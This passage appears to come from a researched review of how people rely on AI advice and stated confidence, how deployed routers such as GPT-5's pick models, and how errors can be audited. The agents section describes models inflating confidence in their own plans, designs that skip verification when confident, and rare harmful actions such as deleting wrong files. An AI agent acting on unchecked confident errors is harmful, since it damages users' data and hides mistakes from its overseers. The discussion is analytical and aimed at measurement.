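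In the overconfident condition, five of the wrong answers in the first 20 rounds were worded emphatically. Participants relied on wrong, confident answers 73% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but for someone who had only the wording to go on, relying on every confident answer was the best choice. About two thirds of the confident answers in those rounds were right, so relying on one earned a third of a point on average, while looking up the answer earned nothing.

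The later rounds are better evidence of harm. Marvin's wording matched its accuracy again in the last 30 rounds, but participants in the overconfident condition still made the right choice only 86% of the time. In the underconfident condition, where Marvin had hedged five right answers in the early rounds, participants recovered to 98%. Those in the overconfident condition relied on only 9% of hedged answers, so most of their remaining mistakes were probably unnecessary checks of confident answers that were right. Five confident errors had led them to check too often, as a router does when its threshold is set too high.

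The groups were small and played for points, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones, so the percentages may be higher than a typical group would achieve.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to abstain from answering. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that are mostly missing from online text so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always answer incorrectly.

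The researchers randomly assigned participants to answer with or without access to the model's advice. In Studies 1 to 3, participants with access could choose whether to see the advice, and in Study 4 it appeared automatically. When money was at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents, and declining to answer earned nothing. The table shows results as shares of all six questions, first without advice and then with it.

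| Study | Participants | Money at stake | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | no | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | no | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | no | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | (as above) | yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | 843 | no | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | (as above) | yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | 853 | no | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | (as above) | yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

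Access to advice cut accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% in the pooled data from conditions without money at stake. It also raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 in Study 2, the only study that measured confidence.

Money made participants somewhat more careful. In Study 3, which reminded them of the stakes before every question, they requested advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they declined more often. Participants could have avoided any loss by declining every question, but in all three studies with stakes, those with access to advice still lost about 6 cents per question on average, while those without it lost about 1 cent (calculated from the shares in the table).

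The researchers assigned access at random, so the advice caused the difference between the groups. The choice of questions also shows that readers mostly failed to detect wrong advice. The groups with advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some readers must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

Because of how the questions were chosen, the results don't show how AI affects accuracy in general. If the model had usually answered the questions correctly, the same willingness to follow it would have raised accuracy. The 9.2% figure also doesn't predict results with newer models. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

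Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That conclusion is too strong, because whether delegation was sensible depends on what participants could know. The described procedure includes no step that would have told them the model was unreliable on these questions. With equal gains and losses, someone who believed the advice was more likely right than wrong should have answered. A fairer test would mix questions the model gets right with questions it gets wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested advice that is usually correct.

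In an interview for IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, Capraro said that participants' behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The paper had not been peer reviewed at the time. By contrast, a study led by the University of Milano-Bicocca found that people use good advice less than they could, according to the university's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026). Whether people rely on advice too much or too little therefore seems to depend on the task and on how good the advice is.

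### What is known about deployed routers

The best-known deployed router is probably the one in GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it based this choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train the router on measured correctness, which responses users preferred and when they switched models.

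This list does not include the model's confidence in an answer. As described, the router resembles the trained routers in laboratory tests that pick a model before receiving an answer, so its performance provides little evidence about confidence as a routing signal.

Two of the three training signals come from users, which may be a weakness. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch models. The third signal, measured correctness, could capture such errors, but the description omits how OpenAI measured it and how much weight it had.

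In its launch announcement, OpenAI claimed that the system "knows when to respond quickly and when to think longer". Fortune (2025) reported user complaints about worse performance, which many people blamed on the router. Neither the claim nor the complaints measure how often the router chose the wrong model.

*RouterArena* (2025), a platform for comparing routers, provides outside measurements of accuracy and cost. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on easy, medium and hard queries, but at a much higher cost. Both GPT-5 and Azure-Router, from Microsoft's cloud service, cost considerably more on hard queries than on easy ones, so both responded to difficulty to some extent. Several other routers cost nearly the same on both.

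These figures measure the models and the router together. A system with very strong models could come first even if it routed queries at random. A test of the router's contribution would have to compare the router's results with those of random routing between GPT-5's two models.

### Agents that act or ask

An agent that acts on a wrong answer may cause harm before anyone can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a design in which a small model picks the agent's next tool in about 30 milliseconds. If the model's confidence is above a threshold (0.65 in the example code), the tool runs immediately. Otherwise, a large language model reasons about the choice.

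The design also allows the agent to skip verification when confidence is high enough. That saves time, but it leaves confident errors unchecked.

Some systems instead ask the agent to judge whether its own plan will succeed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own output than when it presents the same answer as the user's. The agent may therefore overestimate its plan's chance of success. An operator could test for this by presenting the same plan both ways and comparing the two estimates with the outcomes.

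Average calibration can also hide rare failures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to a 2026 finding that frontier models can take actions at very low probabilities, which standard calibration metrics would miss. If an agent deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks, even with a confidence of 0.99, that error changes its expected calibration error (ECE) by at most 0.0001.

Neither finding shows how well agents predict their own success. To measure this, researchers would have to record an agent's prediction before each task, let it attempt the task even when it predicts a low chance of success, and check the result. Gondil's refusal experiment had this structure, but it tested predictions of whether a model would refuse a request, not whether it could complete a task.

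### Errors that ordinary logs miss

None of these accounts of deployed systems gives the error rate among answers accepted in production because the model was confident. The closest figure is the 4.8% from RouteNLP's eight-week customer service trial. It comes from the system's developers and covers only one company.

Ordinary logs are a poor source for the error rate among accepted answers. When a system escalates a query, a person or a stronger model gives a second answer, which the operator can compare with the first. When the system accepts an answer, there is no second answer, so the logs contain much more evidence about low-confidence answers than about high-confidence ones. Complaints fill only part of the gap, since some customers never find out that an answer was wrong.

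A random audit of accepted answers can be small. If about 5% of them are wrong, checking 460 would estimate the error rate to within about 2 percentage points. Publishing the estimated error rate along with the share of queries escalated would let other operators compare systems.

Anyone evaluating a system that refers low-confidence cases to clinicians or other human reviewers also needs to measure how often the reviewers correct the model. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may adopt it, as participants in the user studies often did. Those participants were members of the public answering test questions, so their results may not apply to professionals working in their own field. A hospital could test this by hiding the model's answer from clinicians in a random sample of referred cases and comparing their accuracy with and without it.
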